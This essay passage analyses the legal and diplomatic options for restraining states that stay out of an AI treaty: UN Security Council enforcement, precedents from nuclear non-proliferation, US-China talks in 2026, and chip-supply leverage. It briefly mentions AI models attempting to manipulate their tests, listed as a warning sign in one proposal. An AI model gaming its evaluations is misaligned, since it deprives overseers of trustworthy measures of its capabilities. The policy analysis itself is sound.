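Governments have often been more lenient in practice. Few protested about the strike on Al Kibar, and in November 2026 Britain, France and Germany joined the United States in pressing Iran to admit inspectors to sites that the United States had helped to bomb. But according to the INSS paper, the international community still regards such strikes as aggression, not self-defence. Powerful friends may shield an attacker from punishment without making its strike lawful.

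An AI project would be hard to fit into any of these categories. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that lost control of one would not have meant to attack anybody. Some lawyers argue for a looser definition of imminence, under which a state may act at its last realistic chance to prevent a catastrophic attack. This fits the fear of superintelligence fairly well, because nobody could retaliate afterwards or undo the damage. But Israel made much the same argument about Osirak and lost. The argument would be harder to make about AI, because nobody can say in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, while Israel could at least say what a reactor makes.

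A government might instead plead necessity, a doctrine that can excuse a breach of international law when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse breaches of the most basic rules, which the commission says include the ban on aggression.

Once two states are at war, the laws of war let them attack an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that a data centre can hold both military and commercial data, so Iran's claim that Amazon's sites were military targets is at least arguable. A government already at war with a holdout could make a similar claim about any of the holdout's AI data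 centres that its armed forces used, without having to prove anything about superintelligence.

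## Whether the Security Council can bind states that stay out

Self-defence and necessity give governments weak legal grounds for attacking a holdout that has attacked nobody. The Security Council has stronger legal grounds for acting against one. Article 25 of the United Nations Charter commits members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and nearly every state is a member, including India, which never accepted the NPT. A Council order is therefore the main lawful way to make a state follow a rule it refused to accept.

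### From a threat to a binding order

Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must find that something threatens international peace, or that a state has already broken it or committed aggression, before it can adopt enforcement measures, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. Article 39 gives it the power to make that finding. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, such as embargoes, asset freezes and cuts in transport or communications. If it considers those inadequate, it can turn to military force under Article 42. The Charter's drafters expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal, but none ever signed an agreement to do so. In practice, the Council instead authorises willing governments to use force.

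A resolution on these matters needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter override duties under any other treaty, so a chip-exporting country could not cite a trade agreement to justify supplying a state under a Council embargo.

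Whether a resolution binds states depends largely on its wording. States must comply when the Council "decides" something under Chapter VII, but they can usually ignore what it "urges" or "calls upon" them to do. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Council can also make binding decisions outside Chapter VII, depending on the language and the circumstances. This leaves it unclear whether a word like "demands" is binding.

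### Iraq, South Asia and North Korea

The Council went furthest with Iraq. In April 1991, after a coalition it had authorised drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, it adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles, and any material usable in nuclear weapons, even though the NPT would have let it keep that material under safeguards. Inspectors were to remove or destroy what they found, and a trade embargo stayed in place in the meantime.

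Inspectors acting under Resolution 687 dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme, which is the best evidence that a Council order can disarm a state, but the circumstances were unusual. Iraq had just lost a war and formally accepted the resolution to secure a ceasefire. The Soviet Union, long its main arms supplier, voted in favour. The embargo on Iraq caused great hardship for civilians, and in 2003 the United States and Britain cited the resolution as part of their legal case for invading Iraq over weapons it no longer had. Other governments have since been wary of open-ended resolutions.

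The Council treated India and Pakistan much more gently. It adopted *Security Council resolution 1172* (1998) unanimously on 6 June 1998, a week after Pakistan's last test. In it, the Council condemns the tests and "demands" that neither country test again. But it only "calls upon" them to stop developing weapons and missiles, "urges" them to join the NPT, and "encourages" other states to prevent exports that could help their programmes. The resolution does not mention Chapter VII and imposes no sanctions. UN Press' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) records that Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, noted that it contained no sanctions and called the ones some governments had imposed on their own unjustified. Costa Rica's ambassador acknowledged that, for reasons of global balance, the Council had never protested against earlier nuclear tests.

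Neither India nor Pakistan has tested since, but India had already announced a moratorium and Pakistan had little need for more tests. Both ignored nearly everything else the Council asked of them. It had also asked them to confirm that they would not export weapons technology, while Khan's network was supplying Libya. Governments that wanted to punish the two countries had to rely on their own sanctions, and the American ones lasted only until 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan again.

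Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution legally bound North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of NPT parties, although the country had announced its withdrawal from the treaty three years earlier. This is the closest the Council has come to imposing the treaty on an outsider. The resolution also banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. It cited Article 41 specifically, so that nobody could read it as permission to use force.

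North Korea's ambassador rejected the resolution and walked out, and his country tested five more weapons by 2017. The Council tightened the sanctions several times, with Russian and Chinese votes. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The binding order obliged other states to sanction North Korea, but it could not make the country disarm, and Russia, a permanent member, later lost interest in enforcing it.

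### Resolution 1540 and the holdouts' own arsenals

Less than three months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004), which binds all states, whichever treaties they have signed, without naming any country. It affirms, as the Council had declared in 1992, that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. According to a 2004 Chatham House briefing, this finding allowed the Council to make binding rules under Chapter VII.

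States may not support any non-state actor that tries to get these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, transporting or using them, or from financing an attempt. They must also account for and guard the relevant materials, police their borders, and control exports, with penalties for companies that break the rules.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A government's weapons laboratory acts under lawful authority, so India, Pakistan and Israel could keep their bombs and build more. If Khan made his sales without permission, as he said, the resolution would have obliged Pakistan to stop him. If the government approved the sales, he would not have been a non-state actor, although Pakistan would still have had a duty to control its exports.

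The limit made agreement possible. President Bush asked for a resolution in September 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, his officials spent nearly three months on a draft, three more persuading the other four permanent members, and a final month winning over the rest of the Council. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the plan changed from a broad effort against proliferation into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. American officials wanted a vote in April because Pakistan would take over the Council's presidency in May.

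Pakistan had an elected seat at the time. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that its ambassador, Munir Akram, had argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the best one to oversee non-proliferation. He also did not think the threat from non-state actors was imminent. Pakistan voted in favour after the sponsors had revised the draft three times. According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, Pakistan's delegate described it as a nuclear-weapon state, a status that Resolution 1172 had said it could not have.

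### How states have carried it out

States have complied with Resolution 1540 unevenly, and nobody can do much about those that fall short. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the resolution provides for no sanctions. A committee of all the Council's members reads the reports that states submit. The committee's experts may not approach a government unless it asks, and they may not tell it how best to comply.

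The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws, and states disagree about what is appropriate. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide, but it never produced one. By the Stimson Center's count, 47 states, about a quarter of the UN's membership, have submitted voluntary action plans. A 2020 survey of governments' named contacts reached 105 of 123 countries and got 34 replies. Many respondents found reporting difficult and were unclear about their role.

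But Pakistan in 2004 and India in 2005 passed the kind of law the Council required, though both had objected to its approach. It is hard to say how much the resolution influenced them, because Pakistan was trying to repair its reputation after Khan and India was about to ask Washington for a nuclear deal. At a minimum, both states were willing to accept duties concerning their own companies and scientists when they did not have to limit their arsenals.

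### The objection to a world legislature

India was not on the Council in 2004 and could not vote, but its ambassador set out its objections in writing the day before the vote. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, supported the aim of keeping weapons from terrorists but was concerned that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not give it. He wrote that India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed, or outside standards that went against its constitution or national interests. Pakistan's delegate voted for the resolution but agreed that the Council could not legislate for the world.

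For most of its history, the Council had used Chapter VII against particular states or in particular conflicts. Resolution 1373, on terrorism, departed from this practice after the attacks of September 2001 by imposing general duties on every state, with no end date, and Resolution 1540 followed the same pattern. Critics object that the Council has moved from enforcement into legislation. International law normally rests on states' consent, but these resolutions were decided for all states by fifteen governments, five of them with permanent seats.

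Defenders of Resolution 1540 can answer that every member consented when it joined the UN. The Charter does not limit the Council to threats from a named state, and a treaty would have taken years to negotiate and might still have left out the countries that caused the most concern. These arguments are fairly persuasive for 1540, because the permanent members had to police their own companies too and few governments want terrorists to have nerve gas. A cap on AI training would be harder to defend this way, because it would forbid something that many governments want their companies to do, and the five countries that could veto any penalty against themselves include the two that lead in AI.

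### The sanctions that returned to Iran

The permanent members can also agree in advance to give up a later veto, as they did over Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any party to it could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Under this arrangement, no permanent member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

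France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that they said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. China, Russia and Iran called the notice void, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by keeping some of their own sanctions. In September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief and a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal by six months both failed, with four votes in favour of each. The sanctions returned on 27 September, freezing Iranian assets and banning arms deals, according to UN officials.

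Russia and China deny that this happened. In a joint statement in March 2026, quoted in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, they said the Council could not re-establish the committee that oversees the sanctions. In June they opposed even holding a meeting about the sanctions but lost the vote 11 to 2, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported on 10 September that the IAEA had sent Iran's case to the Council for the first time in 20 years.

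A week later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to renew the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. The panel existed only on paper, since the Council had never approved its members. The United States then called for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). One option is for France, Germany, Britain and the United States to do the monitoring themselves, as a group of governments now does for North Korea. That would leave enforcement largely to countries that would have sanctioned Iran anyway.

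### What an AI resolution could order

An AI resolution would need an Article 39 finding too, and the law would probably allow one. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by an independent research group that follows the Council, describes the Charter as neutral between technologies and the finding as more political than legal. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. Like an epidemic, an uncontrolled AI could cross borders without any government intending harm. But Ebola was already killing people, and superintelligence does not exist. Resolution 1540 is the better precedent on that point, because the Council was acting against weapons that terrorists might get in future.

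A general resolution could copy much of Resolution 1540, requiring every state to license large training runs, keep a register of large computing clusters, control exports of chips and model weights, and report to a committee. Unlike an AI treaty, it would bind states that had not signed the treaty, so a non-signatory would still have to stop its companies from selling chips to a holdout.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 would need a different definition of a non-state actor. Private companies do most frontier AI training, whereas almost none build nuclear weapons. Resolution 1540's definition excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, so a holdout could exempt its leading laboratory by licensing it. To close that gap, the Council would have to forbid governments to run or approve such training, which the sponsors of 1540 never tried to do with nuclear weapons.

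A narrower order against one state would look more like Resolution 1718. The Council could order a holdout to stop training above a limit and admit inspectors, and order everyone else to stop selling it chips or renting it computing power. Article 41 mentions cutting "other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. Security Council Report adds that some also read Article 42, which mentions only air, sea and land forces, as allowing cyber operations. On that reading, the Council could openly authorise the kind of sabotage that governments would be expected to carry out in secret under MAIM.

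The Security Council sanctioned North Korea five days after its first nuclear test. That would be fast enough to stop many forbidden training runs, since a thousand H100s would take about 12 days to reach MIRI's cap. But the Council had dealt with North Korea since the early 1990s, and seismographs around the world recorded the explosion. Evidence about a training run would come mostly from intelligence agencies, and after the intelligence failures over Iraq, many governments would want to see it for themselves. The Council could save time by agreeing on triggers beforehand, as it did with Iran. It could agree, for example, that chip sales to a state stop 30 days after inspectors report a forbidden project, unless the Council votes otherwise. The permanent members would have to give up their veto over the cutoff in advance, and they would presumably exempt themselves from the triggers.

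Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, makes a more modest proposal that the Council extend Resolution 1540 only to AI's role in developing and spreading weapons of mass destruction. She thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. That is true of delivery systems, which the resolution covers only if they are specially designed to deliver such weapons. It is less clearly true of "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to make the weapons. If a government put AI models with expert skills in virology on its control list, it could argue that 1540 already required it to control their export.

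The permanent members might well accept such an extension of Resolution 1540, since none of them wants terrorists to have a model that helps make pathogens. It would be useful against a holdout that let its companies publish dangerous model weights. It would not restrict a government's own superintelligence project, because 1540 is aimed at non-state actors and so does not restrict Israel's bombs either.

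### Whom the veto protects

The five permanent members, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can veto any order against themselves or the states they support. Israel has never faced UN sanctions for ignoring the Council's 1981 call to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, only North Korea has faced a binding order to disarm, and no permanent member was willing to block it. An AI holdout would probably be about as safe as Israel if a permanent member protected it. Without that protection, it might be treated like Iraq, which the Council ordered to disarm in 1991.

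A permanent member can also change its mind after voting for sanctions. It cannot lift them alone, because any of the other four could veto the resolution needed to do so. If the United States and China both voted to sanction an AI holdout, neither could later end the sanctions without the other. But either could stop enforcing them and block the monitors, as Russia has done with North Korea.

The United States and China could not bind holdout states through the Security Council on their own. They would need seven more votes, and Russia, Britain and France could each veto the resolution. Russia could demand major concessions, because its own AI industry is weak and it has little reason to help preserve an American and Chinese lead. Members of an AI treaty could turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Since 1950 the Assembly has claimed the right to recommend collective action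 when the Council is deadlocked, but its recommendations are not binding.

How much of an obstacle the veto would be depends on what the permanent members fear. All five supported Resolution 1540 because terrorists with nuclear weapons would threaten each of them. If they all believed that a holdout was about to lose control of a superintelligence, protecting that state would be close to suicidal, even for its closest ally. If they saw the project mainly as a shift in the balance of power, the holdout's patron might welcome it. So the Council would be most useful in the situation MIRI describes, and least useful against a project that the holdout's patron expected to stay under control.

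### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal debate on AI in July 2023. Before the third, on 24 September 2025, Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) noted that members still had not agreed on what role the Council should have on AI. Speakers at the third debate dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, and many praised what AI could do for peacekeeping. Secretary-General António Guterres again called for a ban on weapons that operate without human control. According to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025), Pakistan's defence minister said that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

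The United States rejected any global governance of AI. According to the Stimson Center, Russia argued that the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere. China spoke of a "people-centered approach" with accountability and international law. On 31 December, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security that took no position on how to govern the technology. The Stimson Center saw this as a way to keep the subject open without a fight over the Council's powers.

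The Council also has little technical advice of its own. In 2024 Switzerland and others persuaded it to pay more attention to scientific developments, but failed to get regular analytical reports from the Secretary-General. The Council has no systematic way to use the work of the General Assembly's scientific panel on AI, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*. It held an informal discussion on 2 September 2026, but the subject was using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

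The New York University study finds that AI's implications for deciding what counts as a threat under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The Council's procedures depend on identifying who is responsible, which AI often makes difficult. The permanent members lack the consensus needed for a new committee or agenda item, so the study recommends adapting existing tools by holding regular briefings and clarifying when AI could trigger Chapter VII. It expects those members to resist limits on the military AI they are developing.

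A hostile permanent member would slow the Council down more than an undeveloped doctrine would. Before Ebola, the Council had never called a disease outbreak a threat to the peace. It was able to do so without a new committee or a settled theory, but only because all five permanent members wanted the outbreak stopped.

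## When the United States or China is the holdout

India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted together, and stronger states decided how far to tolerate them. The United States and China would be the most powerful holdouts from an AI treaty. They lead the field and together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Either can veto a Security Council order, and no other government has the leverage over them that Washington had over Pakistan when it could suspend aid.

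A treaty also loses much more when a leader stays out. Suppose American projects carry a 20 percent risk of a global catastrophe, Chinese projects 10 percent and everyone else's 2 percent, and that joining a treaty cuts a country's risk to a tenth. The formula for independent risks then gives these totals:

| Who joins | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 29.4% |
| Everyone | 3.2% |
| Everyone except China | 12.0% |
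| Everyone except the United States | 21.0% |
| Everyone except both | 28.1% |
| Only the United States and China | 4.9% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the United States and China account for most of the risk. An agreement between those two alone would reduce the risk nearly as much as a universal treaty. A treaty among all the other states would reduce it by almost nothing through limits on its own members, so to be effective it would have to change what the United States and China do.

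### Strong states outside the nuclear treaties

France and China had both tested nuclear weapons before the NPT opened for signature, and both stayed out until 1992. France told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined. It roughly kept to that, though it agreed to sell Pakistan a plutonium extraction plant before backing out in 1978 under American pressure. China denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly, and Chinese experts apparently taught Pakistan how to build a warhead. The treaty survived without France and China, but China's absence helped to make Pakistan another holdout.

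France and China gave up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it recognised any state that had tested before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty could make a similar offer by letting the United States and China keep their existing models and forbidding more powerful ones. But France and China had the bomb when they joined, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something they are still racing to build. France and China also took 22 years to join after the treaty came into force.

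The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows what other states can do when the strongest refuse to join. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the treaty, which bans developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons, and it came into force in 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. The Netherlands was the only NATO country to take part in the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the text. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but so far it has had no visible effect on the size of any arsenal.

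Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also have little that the nuclear powers need. Kazakhstan, which joined in 2019, mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, but the United States and Russia already have far more bomb material than they can use. AI is different because the leading developers keep buying new chips, which several countries besides the United States and China help to make.

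### What the two governments have signed, written and said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, according to Klare. Since then, American policy has moved mostly towards talking to China rather than accepting limits.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown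 software flaws. In DigiChina's forum on the summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it has reasons to resist stricter limits.

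On the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) read this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. China can say this more easily than the United States can, since a limit on the most advanced models would probably bind American companies first.

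The governments then published separate statements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump now uses that term for AI in general, so the name does not show that the talks cover the kind of system MIRI wants to ban. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs.

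On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has four layers of protection: a company's own controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

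If the companies keep their word, the accord could make the United States a more careful holdout. But it does not give other governments a way to check whether they do, and a company under pressure from a competitor could abandon it without breaking any law. The accord mentions possible future legislation, which the American public might support. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said it would be good to slow AI development.

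Within days Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

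Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

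The only signed document is the accord, which is between an American president and American companies. The dialogue and the incident channel are in writing, but in two separate statements that commit each side to talk and to warn the other. The understanding on military AI rests on one official's account of a conversation. None of these limits what either country may train. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

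### Whether a leading power gives up a powerful weapon

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Biological weapons show why the substitute matters. The United States renounced them in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly expanded its programme.

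A treaty that asks the United States and China to stop short of superintelligence faces a serious problem. Governments that expected to control superintelligence would be giving up something much more useful than anthrax, with nothing to replace it. The historical record is less discouraging if they expected to lose control, because a weapon that destroys its owner has little military value. There are few past cases of either kind, so much depends on whether American and Chinese leaders come to believe in that danger.

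Emery-Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for such technologies is non-proliferation combined with norms on use. For AI, that would probably mean the leading states kept their systems, agreed on some rules for using them, and tried to stop others from getting them. The researchers also consider limits backed by verification, but warn that some problems in verifying advanced AI may have no technical solution. Washington and Beijing might find non-proliferation the easiest approach to accept, but it would do the least about the danger MIRI describes, because the two largest projects would continue.

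### Bargaining from a larger lead

Chris McGuire ran American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He would restrict talks to safety while closing the loopholes in chip controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would be more likely to comply because the United States could use its superior models to catch cheating.

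McGuire's main evidence is a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where American technical experts described shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the meeting's failure partly on the choice of delegates, and recommend that both sides send senior officials along with technical experts. The meeting fits both explanations. McGuire also points out that Moscow and Washington agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963 only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and that China's leaders have had no similar experience.

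The early nuclear period gives less support to bargaining from a lead. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to hand them over to an international authority once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union insisted that the Americans destroy them first, refused the plan, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Moscow behaved in 1946 much as McGuire expects Beijing to behave now, but a much larger American lead than the one he proposes did not change its position.

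A larger lead also makes the leader less willing to accept limits. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, and a two-year lead would give a president more to preserve. While widening its lead, the United States would also be developing AI faster, which carries its own risk of losing control. And China could reasonably treat the effort as a bid for dominance, which rivals would be expected to sabotage under MAIM. McGuire's plan therefore suits someone who mainly fears Chinese power much better than someone who fears the technology.

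In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire expected this to be a special case, because he doubted that the two governments would give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in their armed forces. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, they have gone a little further, but they gave up almost nothing by doing so, since neither seems to want AI to start major operations by itself.

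### Agreements that need little trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the United States and China can restrain themselves without trusting each other or agreeing on values. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual growth in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and to have serious enough consequences, that complying makes sense.

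This avoids the question of how fast AI should develop in general, on which the two countries would probably never agree. But the most important signs are inside the laboratories, where a rival would have trouble seeing them. Independent evaluators inside companies, which Amodei has proposed, could report these signs to their own government. Wagman acknowledges that they would not solve the problem of how Beijing would know that an American laboratory had stopped.

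MacCarthy and Schonander would ask only for regular meetings of technical experts who share testing methods and ways of reducing risk, with no negotiation and no concessions. Each government would adopt precautions because it thought them sensible, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe Biden and Xi did with nuclear decisions. The two governments have already set up something close to this, and it could help a company avoid a mistake that another had made. But it gives neither government a reason to stop when stopping would mean losing the lead, which is when a treaty would matter most.

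### What the middle powers could withhold

Other countries could go ahead without the holdout. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims first and add specific duties later in protocols. Governments dealt with the ozone layer this way in the 1980s, and the protocol they added restricted trade with states that stayed out. Reluctant powers could join a framework convention without accepting many specific duties, but they could also refuse every later protocol.

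The late-2025 proposal for middle powers is more ambitious, because it would start without either superpower once members had a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its population. The European Union and India would together meet both thresholds, with roughly 21 percent of GDP and 23 percent of population. India would be hard to replace, because it and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people. Without India, China or the United States, members would have to find a fifth of the world's population in countries that together have less than two-thirds of it.

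The middle powers' best levers are in the chip supply chain, and the levers would work at different speeds:

- **Taiwan** could stop the supply of most new leading chips almost at once, since TSMC fabricates them.
- **South Korea** could hold back high-bandwidth memory. Chip makers would run short once their stocks ran out, and Micron, the American producer, could cover only part of the gap.
- **The Netherlands** could refuse to sell or service ASML's lithography machines. Factories would keep running on the machines they had, so a refusal would mostly slow expansion, while a refusal to service them would reduce output over time.

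None of these would stop the United States from using the chips it already has. If China's roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were about a tenth of the world total, the American share was around 14 million. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that superintelligence would take 5 × 10^28 operations with 2025 methods, those chips could do the work in about six weeks, or in a little over a year if developers used only a tenth of them. A cutoff would probably work better as a threat to future growth, on which American companies have bet enormous sums, than as a way to prevent a training run.

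A cutoff aimed equally at both superpowers would hurt the United States more than China. China already does without ASML's best machines and makes some of its own chips, whereas American companies rely on Taiwan for nearly all their most advanced chips. Washington would see the policy as favoring China and would have many ways to respond. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California. South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, and the Netherlands is in NATO. American companies also supply the AI models that much of the world uses. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public until the government relented.

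Taiwan has the strongest leverage, through its chip industry, but the least freedom to use it. DigiChina's forum describes the industry as Taiwan's best protection, because Washington cannot abandon the island without endangering American AI. Taiwan already keeps TSMC's most advanced processes at home for this reason. But Feifei Hung, an Asia Society researcher, warns that any move that looks like hedging against Washington could cause friction. Taiwan is unlikely to risk that protection for an AI treaty it might not be able to join.

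There is some evidence that a supplier can make Washington bargain. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By the following May the two countries had a truce, China had suspended its controls, and the United States had eased some of its chip controls. But China could hold out in a trade war as the Netherlands could not, and it was asking the United States for relief from tariffs, not to give up a technology. Middle powers would have the best chance if they acted together, asked for something modest such as inspections of the largest training runs, and had allies inside the United States who wanted the same thing.

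### A pact between the two, and terms for everyone else

If the United States and China did agree on limits, they could impose much of the agreement on other countries without a universal treaty. American companies design most AI chips, and the Dutch, Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers have generally gone along with American export controls, if sometimes reluctantly. China could cut off the other main source. A third country that refused the terms would soon have trouble buying replacement chips, and it could not play one superpower off against the other, as Pakistan did for decades by relying on Chinese help and America's need for its cooperation.

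The NPT began in much the same way, with the United States and the Soviet Union putting forward identical drafts in 1967 and then pressing their allies to sign. Nearly every country eventually did, but India, Pakistan and Israel still got the bomb. India rejected a treaty that five states wrote for others and did not fully apply to themselves. A pact that let the two leaders keep building AI while forbidding it to others would invite the same objection from more countries, because AI matters to far more industries than nuclear technology does. Stopping both leaders as well would be easier to defend and would leave a holdout with fewer advances to copy.

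Roughly 18 percent of AI computing power is outside the United States and China. That is more than China has, though American companies probably own much of it. A group of countries with that many chips could matter for as long as the chips lasted. Washington and Beijing would probably have to offer them something, such as access to safe models or a vote in setting the limits, to avoid having to police them. So far the two have backed separate arrangements. China promotes its own world AI organisation, and MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea floated at the G7, the group of rich democracies, for a coalition led by the United States.

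Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider an international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work, an approach many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology when the weapons were new. If a single body did this work, inspectors would have much less to watch elsewhere, but states would give up some sovereignty. The Soviet Union refused a version of this in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Today the United States and China would both have to hand over their leading AI projects, and each would want the other to go first.
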